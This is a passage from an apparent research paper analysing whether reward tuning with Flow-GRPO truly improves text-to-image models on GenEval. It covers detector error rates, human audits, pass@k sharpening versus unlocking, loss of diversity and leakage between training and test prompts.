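Reward tuning also has less room to raise a model's GenEval score if earlier fine-tuning has already raised it. According to *i1*, developers commonly fine-tune generators on the BLIP3o-60K dataset, which earlier work found to raise GenEval scores significantly but not scores on other benchmarks.

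### Rows copied from other papers

Tables of results often combine a group's own measurements with scores copied from earlier papers. Wang and Yu list SD3.5-M at 0.63 overall, with six skill scores that match those in the Flow-GRPO paper to two decimals. They probably copied the row, since a new run would be unlikely to match all six scores. When Zhang and Liu generated new images, they got 0.55 on counting instead of 0.50. The copying does little harm here because Wang and Yu built on the Flow-GRPO code and followed the same settings.

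Copying a published baseline can do more harm in other comparisons. Li and colleagues measured the SD3.5-M base model at 67.3 and their tuned version at 74.1, a gain of 6.8 points. If they had instead used the published baseline of 0.63, or 63 on their scale, the gain would have appeared to be 11.1 points.

### What a comparison must state

*ToPO* comes close to a complete statement of protocol. It gives the prompt file, four images per prompt starting from seed 42, the sampler settings, the resolution and the version of the detection software. A comparison of a base and a tuned model should state:

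- the exact text each generator received, including any rewriting and the instruction that produced it
- the scoring code and its version, the official or strict rule, and the method of averaging
- the number of prompts, the images per prompt and the seeds
- the sampler, denoising steps, guidance and resolution
- the checkpoint, how the developers chose it, and the number of training runs
- which scores the group measured itself and which it copied
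- an interval for the difference that takes account of variation between prompts

Flow-GRPO's gain is far too large for these choices to explain. Zhang and Liu generated new images from both models with the same prompts, seeds and settings, and the score under the official rule rose from 0.65 to 0.94. Khan and colleagues report a gain of 35 points, which is also too large to be sampling error. Their baseline was low, but the gain would still be 23 points with the highest published baseline, 0.68.

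The gain from 0.68 to 0.82 in Yue and colleagues' table is too large to be chance, but it is about as large as the effect of prompt rewriting on SD3.5-large's score. The comparison is valid only if both scores were measured with the same prompts and settings. The same applies to Flow-GRPO's 11-point lead over GPT-4o, since rewriting alone changed Flux.1-dev's score by more than that.

Differences of 2 or 3 points are harder to interpret, and Kamath and colleagues note that many papers report gains of this size over earlier models. With four images per prompt, a 2-point gap can exceed the seed noise, but the two runs of Flow-GRPO differed by that much. Researchers would have to train with each method several times to show that one beats the other by so little.

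## Estimating how far the detector's errors can explain a gain

Flow-GRPO still gains about 30 points when we score both models the same way, but that is a gain in images the detector accepts. To estimate how many of those images people would also accept, we need to know how often the detector is wrong and whether tuning changed its error rates. We can narrow the estimate with calculations from two human studies of GenEval, without generating new images.

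### Agreement with people in 2023

At release, Ghosh and colleagues found that the scorer agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The 1,200 images they tested came in equal numbers from Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL, and a search tool that retrieved real pictures from a web dataset. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, the scorer matched their verdict 91% of the time, so some of its apparent errors were on images that people disagreed about.

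The scorer agreed with people 95% of the time for single objects and 80% to 82% of the time for the other five skills. Almost every single-object image was correct, so a scorer that passed everything would probably have agreed with people more than 95% of the time. For position, the scorer agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other (82% against 80%).

Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both lower a scorer's agreement with people, but they offset each other in a benchmark score. If a scorer wrongly rejects ten images and wrongly accepts ten others, the score is still right. In 2023, wrong rejections were more common. On average across the three sources, people accepted 57 of every 100 images and the scorer accepted 49, though this comparison is rough because the human figures cover 100 of the prompts and the scorer's cover all 553. Since their verdicts differed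 on 17 images in 100, the scorer must have rejected about 12.5 that people accepted and accepted about 4.5 that people rejected. It therefore passed roughly 78% of the correct images and 10% of the wrong ones.

The 78% partly reflects inconsistency among the annotators. By the same arithmetic, one annotator accepts only about 89% of the images that another accepts.

### The 2025 audit

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators released since 2022. Each generated one image for every GenEval prompt, and the six that had been trained with rewritten prompts generated a second set from rewritten versions of the GenEval prompts. Three people judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations in total, and the researchers used the majority judgment. All three people agreed on 85.1% of the images.

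| Generator | Human score | GenEval score | Gap | Human score, rewritten | GenEval score, rewritten | Gap, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| SD3-medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| SD3.5-large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
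| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

The gap (the human score minus the GenEval score) is within about 3 points of zero for the two oldest generators and 17.7 points for Gemini on the original prompts. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap between a fixed scorer and human judgment "benchmark drift". They attribute it to newer generators drawing things that look less like the COCO photographs the detector learned from. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised Stable Diffusion 2.1's dining table with a confidence of 0.91, but labelled Bagel's table a bench. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes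 appear in bathrooms and hands while its birds appear in the sky.

The human scores also depend on how the researchers put the question. In both studies, people judged images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, accepting 57% in 2023 but 42.5% in 2025. The studies differed in their sampled prompts, annotators and instructions. Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to judge position in the flat image, while Kamath and colleagues also accepted an object as above another if that was true in the depicted three-dimensional scene. So the claim that the scorer was well calibrated for older generators rests on the 2025 study. Compared with the 2023 human scores, the scorer's results were already 7 points too low for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 11 points too low for IF-XL.

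### How error rates produce a score

Let $p$ be a generator's human-judged accuracy, $t$ the scorer's pass rate on correct images and $f$ its pass rate on wrong ones. The expected score $s$ is

$$s = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

If 70% of a generator's images are correct and the scorer passes 90% of those and 10% of the wrong ones, the score is $0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.66$.

The formula shows that benchmark drift could appear even if $t$ and $f$ were the same for every generator in the audit. Suppose $t$ were 0.85 and $f$ were 0.15. Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a human score of 42.5, would then have a GenEval score of 44.8, matching its actual score. Gemini with rewritten prompts would score 82.7, within a point of its actual 82.1. With these rates, the formula comes within 6 points of the GenEval score for all fourteen sets of images in the table.

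Much of the growing gap could therefore appear even if the detector were no worse on new images than on old ones. A weak generator produces many wrong images, and the ones that pass by mistake roughly offset the correct ones that fail. As generators improve, wrong images become rare, so there are too few mistaken passes to offset the mistaken rejections, and the gap grows.

This cannot be the whole explanation. People accepted 93.1% of Gemini's images and 92.4% of Qwen-Image's, yet GenEval scored Gemini 6 points lower. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference with 553 images from each generator, so the detector's error rates probably vary between generators, as the dining table and toothbrush examples suggest.

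### What a score of 0.95 requires

A score is a weighted average of $t$ and $f$, so it lies between them. A score of 0.95 therefore requires $t$ to be at least 0.95, unless wrong images pass more often than correct ones, which could happen only if the tuned generator's wrong images reliably fooled the detector.

The audit shows how unusual such a $t$ would be. Since $f$ cannot be negative, $p\,t$ cannot exceed the score $s$, so $t$ is at most $s/p$. This limit is $69.6/77.0$, or 0.90, for SD3.5-large on the original prompts and $82.1/96.7$, or 0.85, for Gemini with rewritten prompts. It is below 0.95 for every set of images except Stable Diffusion 2.1's, where the formula gives no useful limit because the scorer passed more images than people did. If SD3.5-large had drawn every image correctly and the scorer's pass rate on correct images had stayed the same, the model would have scored at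 most about 0.90.

Flow-GRPO's tuned model scored 0.95. If the detector passed the base model's correct images at the same rate as SD3.5-large's, that rate must have risen by at least 5 points during tuning. Part of the measured gain therefore probably comes from images that are easier for the detector to accept. Zhang and Liu describe a change in style that would have this effect. In their account, the tuned model draws two objects apart on a plain background, while the base model often merged them into one scene.

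This inference combines results from two studies and appears in neither. Kamath and colleagues did not audit SD3.5-M or any tuned version of it, and Zhang and Liu did no human evaluation. SD3.5-large is bigger than SD3.5-M. SD3-medium may be a closer match, and its limit of 0.93 is nearer to 0.95. These limits have a sampling error of about 3 points either way, which is enough to bring SD3-medium's up to 0.95 but not SD3.5-large's.

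The average $t$ also depends on the mix of prompts, so it can change even if the detector treats each kind of image as before. A base model's correct images come mostly from easy prompts, such as single objects, while the tuned model also succeeds on position and attribute binding. This difference probably strengthens the inference, because the detector's agreement with people in 2023 was lower on the harder skills. If the detector rejects more correct images on those skills, the tuned model's average should have fallen, so its images must have become easier to recognise within each skill for the average to reach 0.95. But low agreement can also come from wrong images that pass, and neither study reports $t$ separately for each skill.

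### How large the true gain can be

Solving the formula for $p$ gives the human-judged accuracy behind a score, provided that $t$ is larger than $f$:

$$p = \frac{s - f}{t - f}$$

For a base score of 0.63 and a tuned score of 0.95, the true gain depends on four unknown rates. The table below shows five sets of assumptions.

| Base model, $t$ and $f$ | Tuned model, $t$ and $f$ | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | True gain in points |
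|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 63% | 95% | 32 |
| 0.90, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 70% | 95% | 25 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.97, 0.30 | 66% | 97% | 31 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 1.00, 0.50 | 66% | 90% | 24 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 1.00, 0.80 | 66% | 75% | 9 |

The upper bound on the real gain is fairly firm. In the audit, people accepted 5 to 7 percentage points more of the images from SD3-medium and SD3.5-large than the detector did. If the same holds for SD3.5-M, its human-judged accuracy before tuning was about 68% to 70%, so tuning could have raised it by at most about 32 points.

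We can't set a comparable lower bound, because the scores don't limit how many wrong images from the tuned model could pass. But we can calculate what share would have to pass to produce a false gain. If the base model's accuracy was 70% and tuning did not change it, 30% of the tuned model's images would be wrong. Even if every correct image passed, the detector would have to accept 83% of the wrong ones for the score to reach 0.95. If half the measured gain were real and accuracy rose to 86%, it would still have to accept 64% of them. The rough 2023 estimate of this rate was 10%.

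That makes an entirely false gain implausible, but the comparison with the 2023 study is weaker than it looks because the generators in that study had not been trained on the detector's output. Reward tuning reinforces wrong images that pass the detector as strongly as correct ones. The relevant rate is therefore how often the detector passes the tuned model's wrong images, and measuring it requires people to judge those images.

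A measured gain has three sources, which we can separate by writing the base model's values with a 0 and the tuned model's with a 1:

$$s_1 - s_0 = (p_1 - p_0)(t_0 - f_0) + p_1(t_1 - t_0) + (1 - p_1)(f_1 - f_0)$$

From left to right, the terms are the effects of the generator drawing more correct images, of correct images passing the detector more often, and of wrong images passing it more often. In the third row of the table, where accuracy rises from 66% to 97%, these effects contribute 24.6, 6.8, and 0.6 points, respectively.

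In this example, more than a fifth of the measured 32-point gain comes from changes in the detector's behaviour, yet the true gain is 31 points. This is because constant detector errors shrink the measured gain, and easier recognition happened to make up for that loss. If the detector had passed 90% of correct images and 10% of incorrect ones throughout, each extra correct image would have added only 0.8 of an image to the score. So even if we knew that some of the rise came from easier recognition, we couldn't subtract that part and treat the remainder as the true gain.

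### Why one correction does not fit every generator

Measuring the detector's errors on one model is not enough to adjust every published score. Adding SD3.5-large's gap of 7.4 points to the tuned model's score of 95 gives 102.4, and dividing 0.95 by SD3.5-large's limit of 0.90 gives a human-judged accuracy of about 106%. Both results are impossible, so the detector's errors on the tuned model must differ from its errors on SD3.5-large.

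A fixed correction can also be wrong even when the corrected scores are possible. Adding the same amount to every score would leave Gemini 6 points behind Qwen-Image on the original prompts, although people rated Gemini slightly higher. The same generator may also need different corrections for original and rewritten prompts. With rewritten prompts, the gap for Flux.1-dev grew from 10.1 to 15.7 points, while the gap for Gemini shrank from 17.7 to 14.6. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs separate estimates of $t$ and $f$ for each model, based on people's judgments of samples of both the passed and the rejected images.

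### Errors on individual prompts

Single prompts show how the pass rate can change while the accuracy stays the same. For example, SD3.5-M draws a purple toy for "a purple bear". Zhang and Liu recorded 0 correct images out of 32, but all of them passed when scored again as teddy bears. The version of Flow-GRPO tuned with a KL penalty still draws the toy and scores 0, while the version tuned without the penalty draws an animal and scores 32.

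Whether that is an improvement depends on what people accept as a bear. If they accept the toy, accuracy on this prompt was 100% before and after tuning, and the whole rise is a change in $t$. If they want an animal, the rise is real. The effect on the benchmark is small, since one colour prompt counts for about 0.2 points of the overall score, but how "bear" is read also affects longer prompts. For "a red train and a purple bear", the version with the penalty succeeds in 1 of 32 images and the version without it in 13.

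"A brown orange" has the same pattern of scores, but here the detector's rejections are easier to justify. The base model and the version with the penalty draw an orange-coloured fruit instead of a brown one, while the version without the penalty draws a dried brown slice and passes 31 times in 32. For "a black kite and a green bear", all three models draw a bird of prey and never pass. The prompt is ambiguous, and a bird is a defensible match because the black kite is a species of bird.

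Position prompts matter more, because they contribute the most to the gain. In two of Zhang and Liu's examples, the base model scores 0 out of 32 for different reasons:

- For "a dog right of a tie", it usually draws a dog wearing a tie. The detector finds both objects in 30 images and the requested arrangement in none. People would presumably reject most of these as well, so the tuned model's 29 successes are probably a real gain.
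- For "a book above a laptop", it draws a book lying on a laptop, often hiding it, and the detector finds both objects in only 12 images. An annotator who followed the 2025 instructions could accept a book on top of a laptop as above it. Some of the rise to 31 successes may therefore come from images that suit the detector better.

Kamath and colleagues' example of a suitcase under a table shows how GenEval's rule for boxes can reject a correct image. Suppose the table's box is 300 pixels tall and the suitcase's is 220, and both end at the floor. The suitcase's centre is then 40 pixels lower than the table's. The image fails because the rule requires a distance of more than a tenth of the combined heights, or 52 pixels. A suitcase 100 pixels tall in the same place would pass, since its centre would be 100 pixels lower and the required distance only 40. Training on this rule therefore encourages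 a model to draw small suitcases, or to place the suitcase well below the table instead of under it.

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) looked at rejected images more systematically in *EPIC*. Their method improves a generated image by checking it against each requirement and then editing or redrawing it. It scored 90.0% on GenEval, and the detector rejected 227 of its images. They asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to judge those 227, and it accepted 190 (84%).

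| Skill | Images GenEval rejected | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

Several of the disputed images show familiar objects in unusual colours. The detector found no stop sign when the prompt asked for a yellow one, and no carrot when it asked for a blue one. It may have learned to identify objects partly by their usual colour.

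Mun and colleagues warn that 84% is not the share of correct images that GenEval rejects, because the audit covered only rejected images. We can estimate that share from their counts. The scores are consistent with four images for each of the 553 prompts, or 2,212 in total, of which 1,985 passed. If GPT-5.5 was right that 190 of the rejected images were correct, and every image that passed was also correct, GenEval passed 1,985 of 2,175 correct images, so $t$ is 0.91. Any wrong images among those that passed would lower this figure.

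This is close to the limit of 0.90 for SD3.5-large, although it comes from a different generator and a different kind of judge. But GPT-5.5, like other vision-language models, also makes errors. If only half of the 190 images were really correct, $t$ could be as high as 0.95, which is just high enough for a tuned model's score.

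## Comparing the tuned model with repeated samples from the base model

Even if people accepted every image that the detector passes, a rise from 0.63 to 0.95 could come entirely from sharpening, meaning that the tuned model reliably draws what the base model already drew sometimes. We can test whether tuning also let the model draw things the base model couldn't by giving the base model more attempts at each prompt.

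The same question came up earlier for language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tuned with reinforcement learning beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested tuned models on math problems that their base models had failed, and found that tuning only modestly expanded what the models could solve.

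### Success within k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it for a model that writes programs. The model solved 28.8% of the test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

To estimate pass@k for an image prompt, we generate $n$ images, count the $m$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ images would include at least one of them:

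$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ images from all $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. With 32 images, 5 of them correct, there are 10,518,300 possible sets of eight, and 2,220,075 of those contain no correct image. Pass@8 is therefore $1 - 0.21$, or about 0.79. The simpler formula $1-(1-m/n)^k$ gives 0.74, but Chen and colleagues advise against it because it is biased.

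A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its prompts, and models with the same first-attempt score can have very different pass@k scores. A model that succeeds half the time on every prompt has a pass@8 above 99%, while one that always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest has a pass@8 of 50%.

Chen and colleagues also point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that can always pick out a correct sample. It measures whether any of the k samples is correct, but a real user or program may fail to find that sample.

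### Results for the six skills

Zhang and Liu applied this measure to Flow-GRPO and its base model on all 553 GenEval prompts. They gave both models the same 32 seeds per prompt and scored the images under the strict rule. For each skill, they looked for the smallest $k$ at which the base model's pass@k reached the tuned model's first-attempt score.

| Skill | Base, first attempt | Tuned, first attempt | Base images needed to match one tuned image | Base, pass@32 | Tuned, pass@32 |
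|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | more than 128 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.91 | 31 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

They call a skill sharpened if 32 or fewer base images match one tuned image and pass@32 rises by no more than 0.02. They call it unlocked if even 32 base images are not enough to match one tuned image. All other skills are mixed. By these definitions, tuning sharpened the first four skills and unlocked position.

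The results for attribute binding are mixed. The base model needs eight images per prompt to match the tuned model's success rate with one, as expected if tuning sharpened an existing skill, but tuning also raises pass@32 by 0.08. On ten of these prompts, all 32 of the base model's images failed. The tuned model solved nine of the ten at least once, but unreliably, with an average success rate of 24% across the ten.

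The overall figure of 31 base images is misleading, since five skills need between 4 and 10 and position needs more than 128. On its own, this average greatly overstates how many images counting needs and greatly understates how many position needs.

Using GenEval's official rule changes only one label. Attribute binding goes from mixed to sharpened, because an extra object was the only reason six of its ten unsolved prompts had failed.

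### What happened to position

When Zhang and Liu sampled more images per position prompt, the base model's pass@k reached 0.81 with 64 images and 0.89 with 128, still below the tuned model's first-attempt score of 0.94. Since the last doubling added 8 points, a few hundred base images would probably match one tuned image. "Unlocked" therefore means that the base model needs a very large number of samples to succeed, which is a weaker claim than saying it cannot succeed at all.

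Results on individual prompts support this reading. For 31 position prompts, the base model's first 32 images were all wrong, but it solved 20 of these prompts at least once within 128 images. It drew "a cup left of an umbrella" correctly in 4 of 128 images, while the tuned model did so in all 32 of its images. The base model solved none of the other 11 prompts within 128 images, but the tuned model drew them correctly 92% of the time on average.

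Still, there are two reasons to think that tuning did more than make the base model's occasional successes more common. One comes from scoring the objects and their arrangement separately. Across all position prompts, the base model draws both objects exactly once in 40% of its images and arranges them as requested in 39% of those. For the tuned model, the figures are 96% and 98%. On the 31 hardest prompts, the base model's arrangement was right in only 56 of the 1,114 images that contained both objects, or 5%. That slightly understates its ability, because Zhang and Liu chose these prompts for having no success in the first 32 images. Without those images, the figure is about 6.5%. So the base model can often draw the two objects, but it strongly tends toward some other layout.

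The other reason is that the tuned model's success rate on a position prompt hardly depends on how well the base model did. For the other skills, it depends on it a great deal:

| Correct base images out of 32 | 0 | 1–2 | 3–8 | 9–16 | 17–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned success rate, position | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Tuned success rate, other skills | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

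Zhang and Liu give this evidence the most weight. It is not conclusive, because a strong enough boost would push every prompt's success rate close to 100% wherever it started. But the boost would have to be much larger for some prompts than for others. Going from about 39% to 95% multiplies the odds of success by roughly 30, and going from below 2.3% to 92% multiplies them by at least about 490.

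Bhatnagar found similar unevenness with 398 new prompts written in GenEval's style. Tuning multiplied the odds of a correct image by six on average, but the factor varied between prompts much more than sampling noise could explain. Applying the average factor to every prompt would give an accuracy of 61.5%, but the tuned model reached 68.0%.

### How one training run could do both

Zhang and Liu explain the difference by separating what training on a prompt does for that prompt from what it does for others.

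For a given prompt, the update can only make some kinds of image in the sampled group more likely and others less likely. It cannot make the model sample more widely when every image fails, because the developers fix the amount of random noise at each step and the network sets only the mean. If this re-weighting were the only effect of tuning, the tuned model's success rate on the first attempt could at most approach the base model's rate of succeeding at least once in about as many attempts as the prompt receives during training.

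The reward for position prompts illustrates this limit. An image gets 1 if it shows both objects once in the requested arrangement, 0.75 if it shows both once in another arrangement, and 1/3 if one object is missing or doubled. Suppose no image in a group for "a dog right of a tie" has the right arrangement, and most show a dog wearing the tie. The detector finds both objects in such images, so they already score 0.75. Training on this group can discourage the model from leaving out or doubling an object, but it does not favour putting the dog on the right.

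The model has to learn this from other prompts. The same network weights handle every prompt, so training on a successful image of "a cat right of a chair" also changes how the model draws the dog and the tie. If both prompts fail for the same reason, such as the model giving little weight to the word "right", a correction learned from one also helps the other. This requires a fault that many prompts share, some successes to learn from, and enough such prompts in training. Position prompts meet all three conditions. The base model gets 16% of the images right, and position prompts make up 62% of the distinct training prompts.

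A failure specific to one word, such as drawing "a purple bear" as a toy, gets no such help, and the KL penalty discourages changes to how the model draws bears.

Several results fit this account. Training included no single-object prompts, yet first-attempt success on them rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so improvements carry over between prompts. When Zhang and Liu halved the strength of the adapter, the small set of weights that tuning adds to the base model, it still raised pass@16 on position from 0.60 to 0.96. This suggests that a single broad change helps nearly all of these prompts. In their small training runs with held-out objects, sharpening appeared before unlocking, which also fits this account.

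Bhatnagar adds evidence about which generation steps produce the gain. On 33 prompts with large gains, he let the tuned model perform the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model the rest, and 89% of the gain remained. When the base model performed the first 8 steps and the tuned model the rest, only 30% remained. The early steps settle the coarse structure of an image, so we would expect this result if tuning mainly changed the layout.

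The account is still a hypothesis, because Zhang and Liu did not measure whether updates from different position prompts push the weights in the same direction. Position also had the most distinct training prompts and the most room to improve, and those explanations can't be distinguished from a shared fault using the released checkpoints.

### Three ways to divide the gain

Under the strict rule, the average success rate rose by 40.7 points, from 50.6% to 91.3%. Zhang and Liu break down this gain in three different ways, and how much of it seems new varies considerably between them.

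| Question | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| How much falls on prompts with no correct image among 32 from the base model? | 15% |
| How much comes from position prompts? | 35% |
| How much is still missing after picking the best of 8 base images? | 27% |

The 15% is a minimum for unlocking. It leaves out every prompt that the base model solved at least once in 32 attempts, including position prompts that went from a single lucky image to near-perfect reliability. It would also shrink with more base images, since the base model would then solve some of the prompts it had missed.

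Dividing by skill avoids that problem because it groups all position prompts together, whether or not the base model happened to solve them. Of the 35% that position contributes, 22 percentage points come from prompts the base model had solved at least once and 13 from the rest. A developer can use this division to see which skill to credit, but the result depends on the benchmark's mix of prompts. Position makes up 18% of GenEval, and it would contribute more on a test with more position prompts.

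The division by selection is the most useful one for deciding whether to train at all. In it, each prompt's recovered score is the base model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images succeeds, capped at the tuned model's success rate. For example, if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and the tuned model 95%, the base model's pass@8 is about 57%, so selection recovers 47 of the 85 points gained. Over the whole benchmark, picking from 4, 8 or 32 base images recovers 59%, 73% or 85% of the gain. With 8 images, selection recovers only 41% of the gain on position but 90% on the other five skills. These figures assume that the scorer used for the test also picks the images.

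### Text rendering

The pattern extends beyond object prompts. Zhang and Liu also tested the Flow-GRPO checkpoint tuned to write requested words in an image, on 200 prompts that were not in its training set. They counted an image as correct if text-recognition software read back exactly those words, ignoring capitalization and spaces.

First-attempt success rose from 0.19 to 0.64 after tuning, a rate the base model matches when it generates 12 images per string. Pass@32 also rose, from 0.79 to 0.97, so the result is mixed. The base model failed to write 42 of the strings in any of its 32 attempts, and the tuned model wrote 37 of those at least once. "Unlock Secrets", for example, went from 0 correct images to 28.

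Pass@32 rose by 0.11 for strings of up to 13 characters and by 0.26 for those of 17 or more, where the base model had scored lower. But the tuned model's success rate still depended heavily on the base model's, unlike on position prompts.

### How much the labels depend on headroom and the scorer

We can learn little about what reward tuning can do from the four skills labeled "sharpened", because the base model solved 347 of their 353 prompts within 32 images per prompt, leaving almost nothing to unlock. Of the remaining six, the tuned model solved three, including "a carrot and a couch" in 31 of 32 images, and failed completely on the other three. Six prompts are too few to support a general conclusion. A fair test of whether tuning can unlock counting would need prompts that the base model cannot solve through repeated sampling.

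The scorer is a bigger worry, since the detector that supplied the reward also scores every image in the study. Its errors affect pass@k more than first-attempt scores, because one wrong acceptance makes a prompt count as solved. If the detector independently accepted 10% of wrong images, a model that drew 32 wrong images for a prompt would still appear to solve it 97% of the time. Real errors tend to repeat within a prompt, so the effect is probably much smaller, but it makes the base model's coverage look better than it is, which favours the label "sharpened". Rejecting correct base images, perhaps including the book lying on a laptop, has the opposite effect and can make a skill look unlocked.

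For each of his 398 prompts, Bhatnagar had a person look through up to eight base images, one after another, until one was correct. On prompts without a position, the first three base images included a correct one 76.2% of the time, about the same as the 75.9% for a single tuned image. On position prompts, eight base images included a correct one only 51.9% of the time, against 92.4% for one tuned image. Seeing the base images in sequence may have made people more lenient towards the base model, but that could only have narrowed the gap on position. The contrast between position and the other skills therefore does not depend on the training scorer.

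Bhatnagar also counted the prompts that only one model could solve, and had people confirm the successes. With up to 128 images for each of the harder prompts, the tuned model alone solved 20 and the base model alone solved 3, or 5 after the labellers agreed on rules for disputed colours and counts. Thirteen of the 20 involved a position. When he gave the base model 1,024 attempts at each of the 20, it solved half of them. Most of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". People checked only images that automatic judges had passed, so the base model may have solved a few more.

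### Less variety, and weaker results at large k

If tuning steers many seeds towards the images that scored well, the tuned model's images should vary less, and they do. Zhang and Liu generated eight images for each of 200 prompts and measured the distance between them using features from DINOv2, a vision model. The average distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after tuning. Some of this drop could reflect fewer failures, since wrong images differ in many ways, but the distance among correct images alone also fell, from 0.34 to 0.24. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that other generators tuned with this kind of group-based method also lose variety, repeating similar faces and camera angles.

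Lost variety can reduce accuracy on hard prompts. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) generated 128 images for each GenEval 2 prompt and kept the one a VQA judge scored highest. With one image per prompt, the model tuned with Flow-GRPO scored 0.235 and the base model 0.180. They were level at 32 images, and at 128 the base model scored 0.685 and the tuned model 0.666.

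To explain the reversal, Wang and Ying rank each model's images for a prompt from worst to best. Let $\Delta Q(u)$ be the tuned model's average advantage at rank $u$, where 0 is the worst image and 1 the best. Its advantage after selecting from $N$ images is

$$A_N = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Every rank counts equally when $N = 1$, but the top 1% of images receives about 72% of the weight when $N = 128$. Tuning improved typical images but made the best ones slightly worse, so its advantage disappeared as $N$ grew. On the longest prompts, with 9 or 10 parts, tuning barely changed the first attempt and lowered the result at $N = 128$.

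This result doesn't overturn the finding on position, because the GenEval 2 scores combine several skills and give partial credit. Selecting and scoring images with the same judge also favors images that it scores too highly, and a more varied model creates more opportunities for such errors. But the result shows that higher pass@32 on short prompts doesn't guarantee better coverage on long ones.

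### Why sharpening still matters to users

For a user who takes a single image, an increase from 50% to 95% on two-object prompts is a large improvement, even if a set of ten images from the base model would have included a correct one just as often. Zhang and Liu accept this and object only to treating the whole gain as newly learned ability.

The pass@k figures also leave out the work of finding the correct image among the samples. When a vision-language model chose among 16 base images in Bhatnagar's tests, people judged its choices about 6 points less accurate than single tuned images. Generating and choosing took 28.7 seconds of GPU time per prompt, compared with 1.75 for one tuned image. At that rate, the tuned model makes up for every 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. Flow-GRPO's GenEval training reportedly took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which a service would recover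 after roughly 267,000 prompts. A developer who needs only a few hundred pictures would do better to sample from the base model.

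## Testing on objects, counts and combinations left out of training

GenEval's prompts use the same templates and objects as Flow-GRPO's training set, but users will ask for other things. A developer can find out how far a gain extends by leaving some content out of the tuning and testing on it. The choice of what to leave out determines how much a good result shows.

### What a developer can leave out

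The table runs from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Left out of tuning | Example of a test | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt string | "a cup left of an umbrella", after practice with cups and umbrellas in other prompts | the model did not just learn individual prompts |
| A pairing | "a purple bear", after practice with other purple things and bears of other colours | it can combine parts that it practised separately |
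| An object class | "a zebra right of a bed", after tuning without zebras | it can apply a skill to objects it did not practise |
| A larger count | six cups, after practice with two to four | it can go beyond the practised range |
| More clauses | three objects with colours and positions, after practice with two | it can meet more conditions at once |
| A relation | "a cup behind a dog", after practice with left, right, above and below | it follows relation words in general |

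This order is a judgement, and the middle rows could change places. A new object class may be an easier test than a larger count, because pretraining, the generator's original training on captioned images, has usually included the object. SD3.5-M scored 0.96 on single-object prompts for the 20 classes that Liu and colleagues left out of tuning, so it could already draw nearly all of them. "Unseen" in these studies means absent from the reward-tuning prompts. The tuned model only needs to learn how to count, colour or place the object. To test a generator on objects it was never trained on, a developer would have to remove them from the pretraining data and train a new generator.

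### How left-out content leaks back in

Excluding the exact test prompts may leave close equivalents in the training set. Zhang and Liu counted 20,588 distinct position prompts in the released Flow-GRPO training file, roughly 81% of all that the templates allow. Unless the developers also removed mirrored prompts, about four in five of the position prompts in the test have a mirrored version in training, such as "an umbrella right of a cup" for "a cup left of an umbrella". The few counting prompts recur far more often, about 92 times each, and take up 14,706 lines of the file.

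A colour–object pair missing from one prompt template can still appear in training through another. GenEval's colour test includes "a purple bear", a string that doesn't appear in the training file. But the file also has 8,824 attribute-binding prompts with two coloured objects each, or 17,648 colour–object pairs. Ten colours and 80 classes allow only 800 different pairs, so the average pair occurs about 22 times. A model tuned on this file has very probably been trained on purple bears alongside other objects. A clean split would remove the pair from every template while keeping purple with other objects and bears in other colours. It would also need a baseline for each pair, because a purple bear is a less ordinary request than a brown one.

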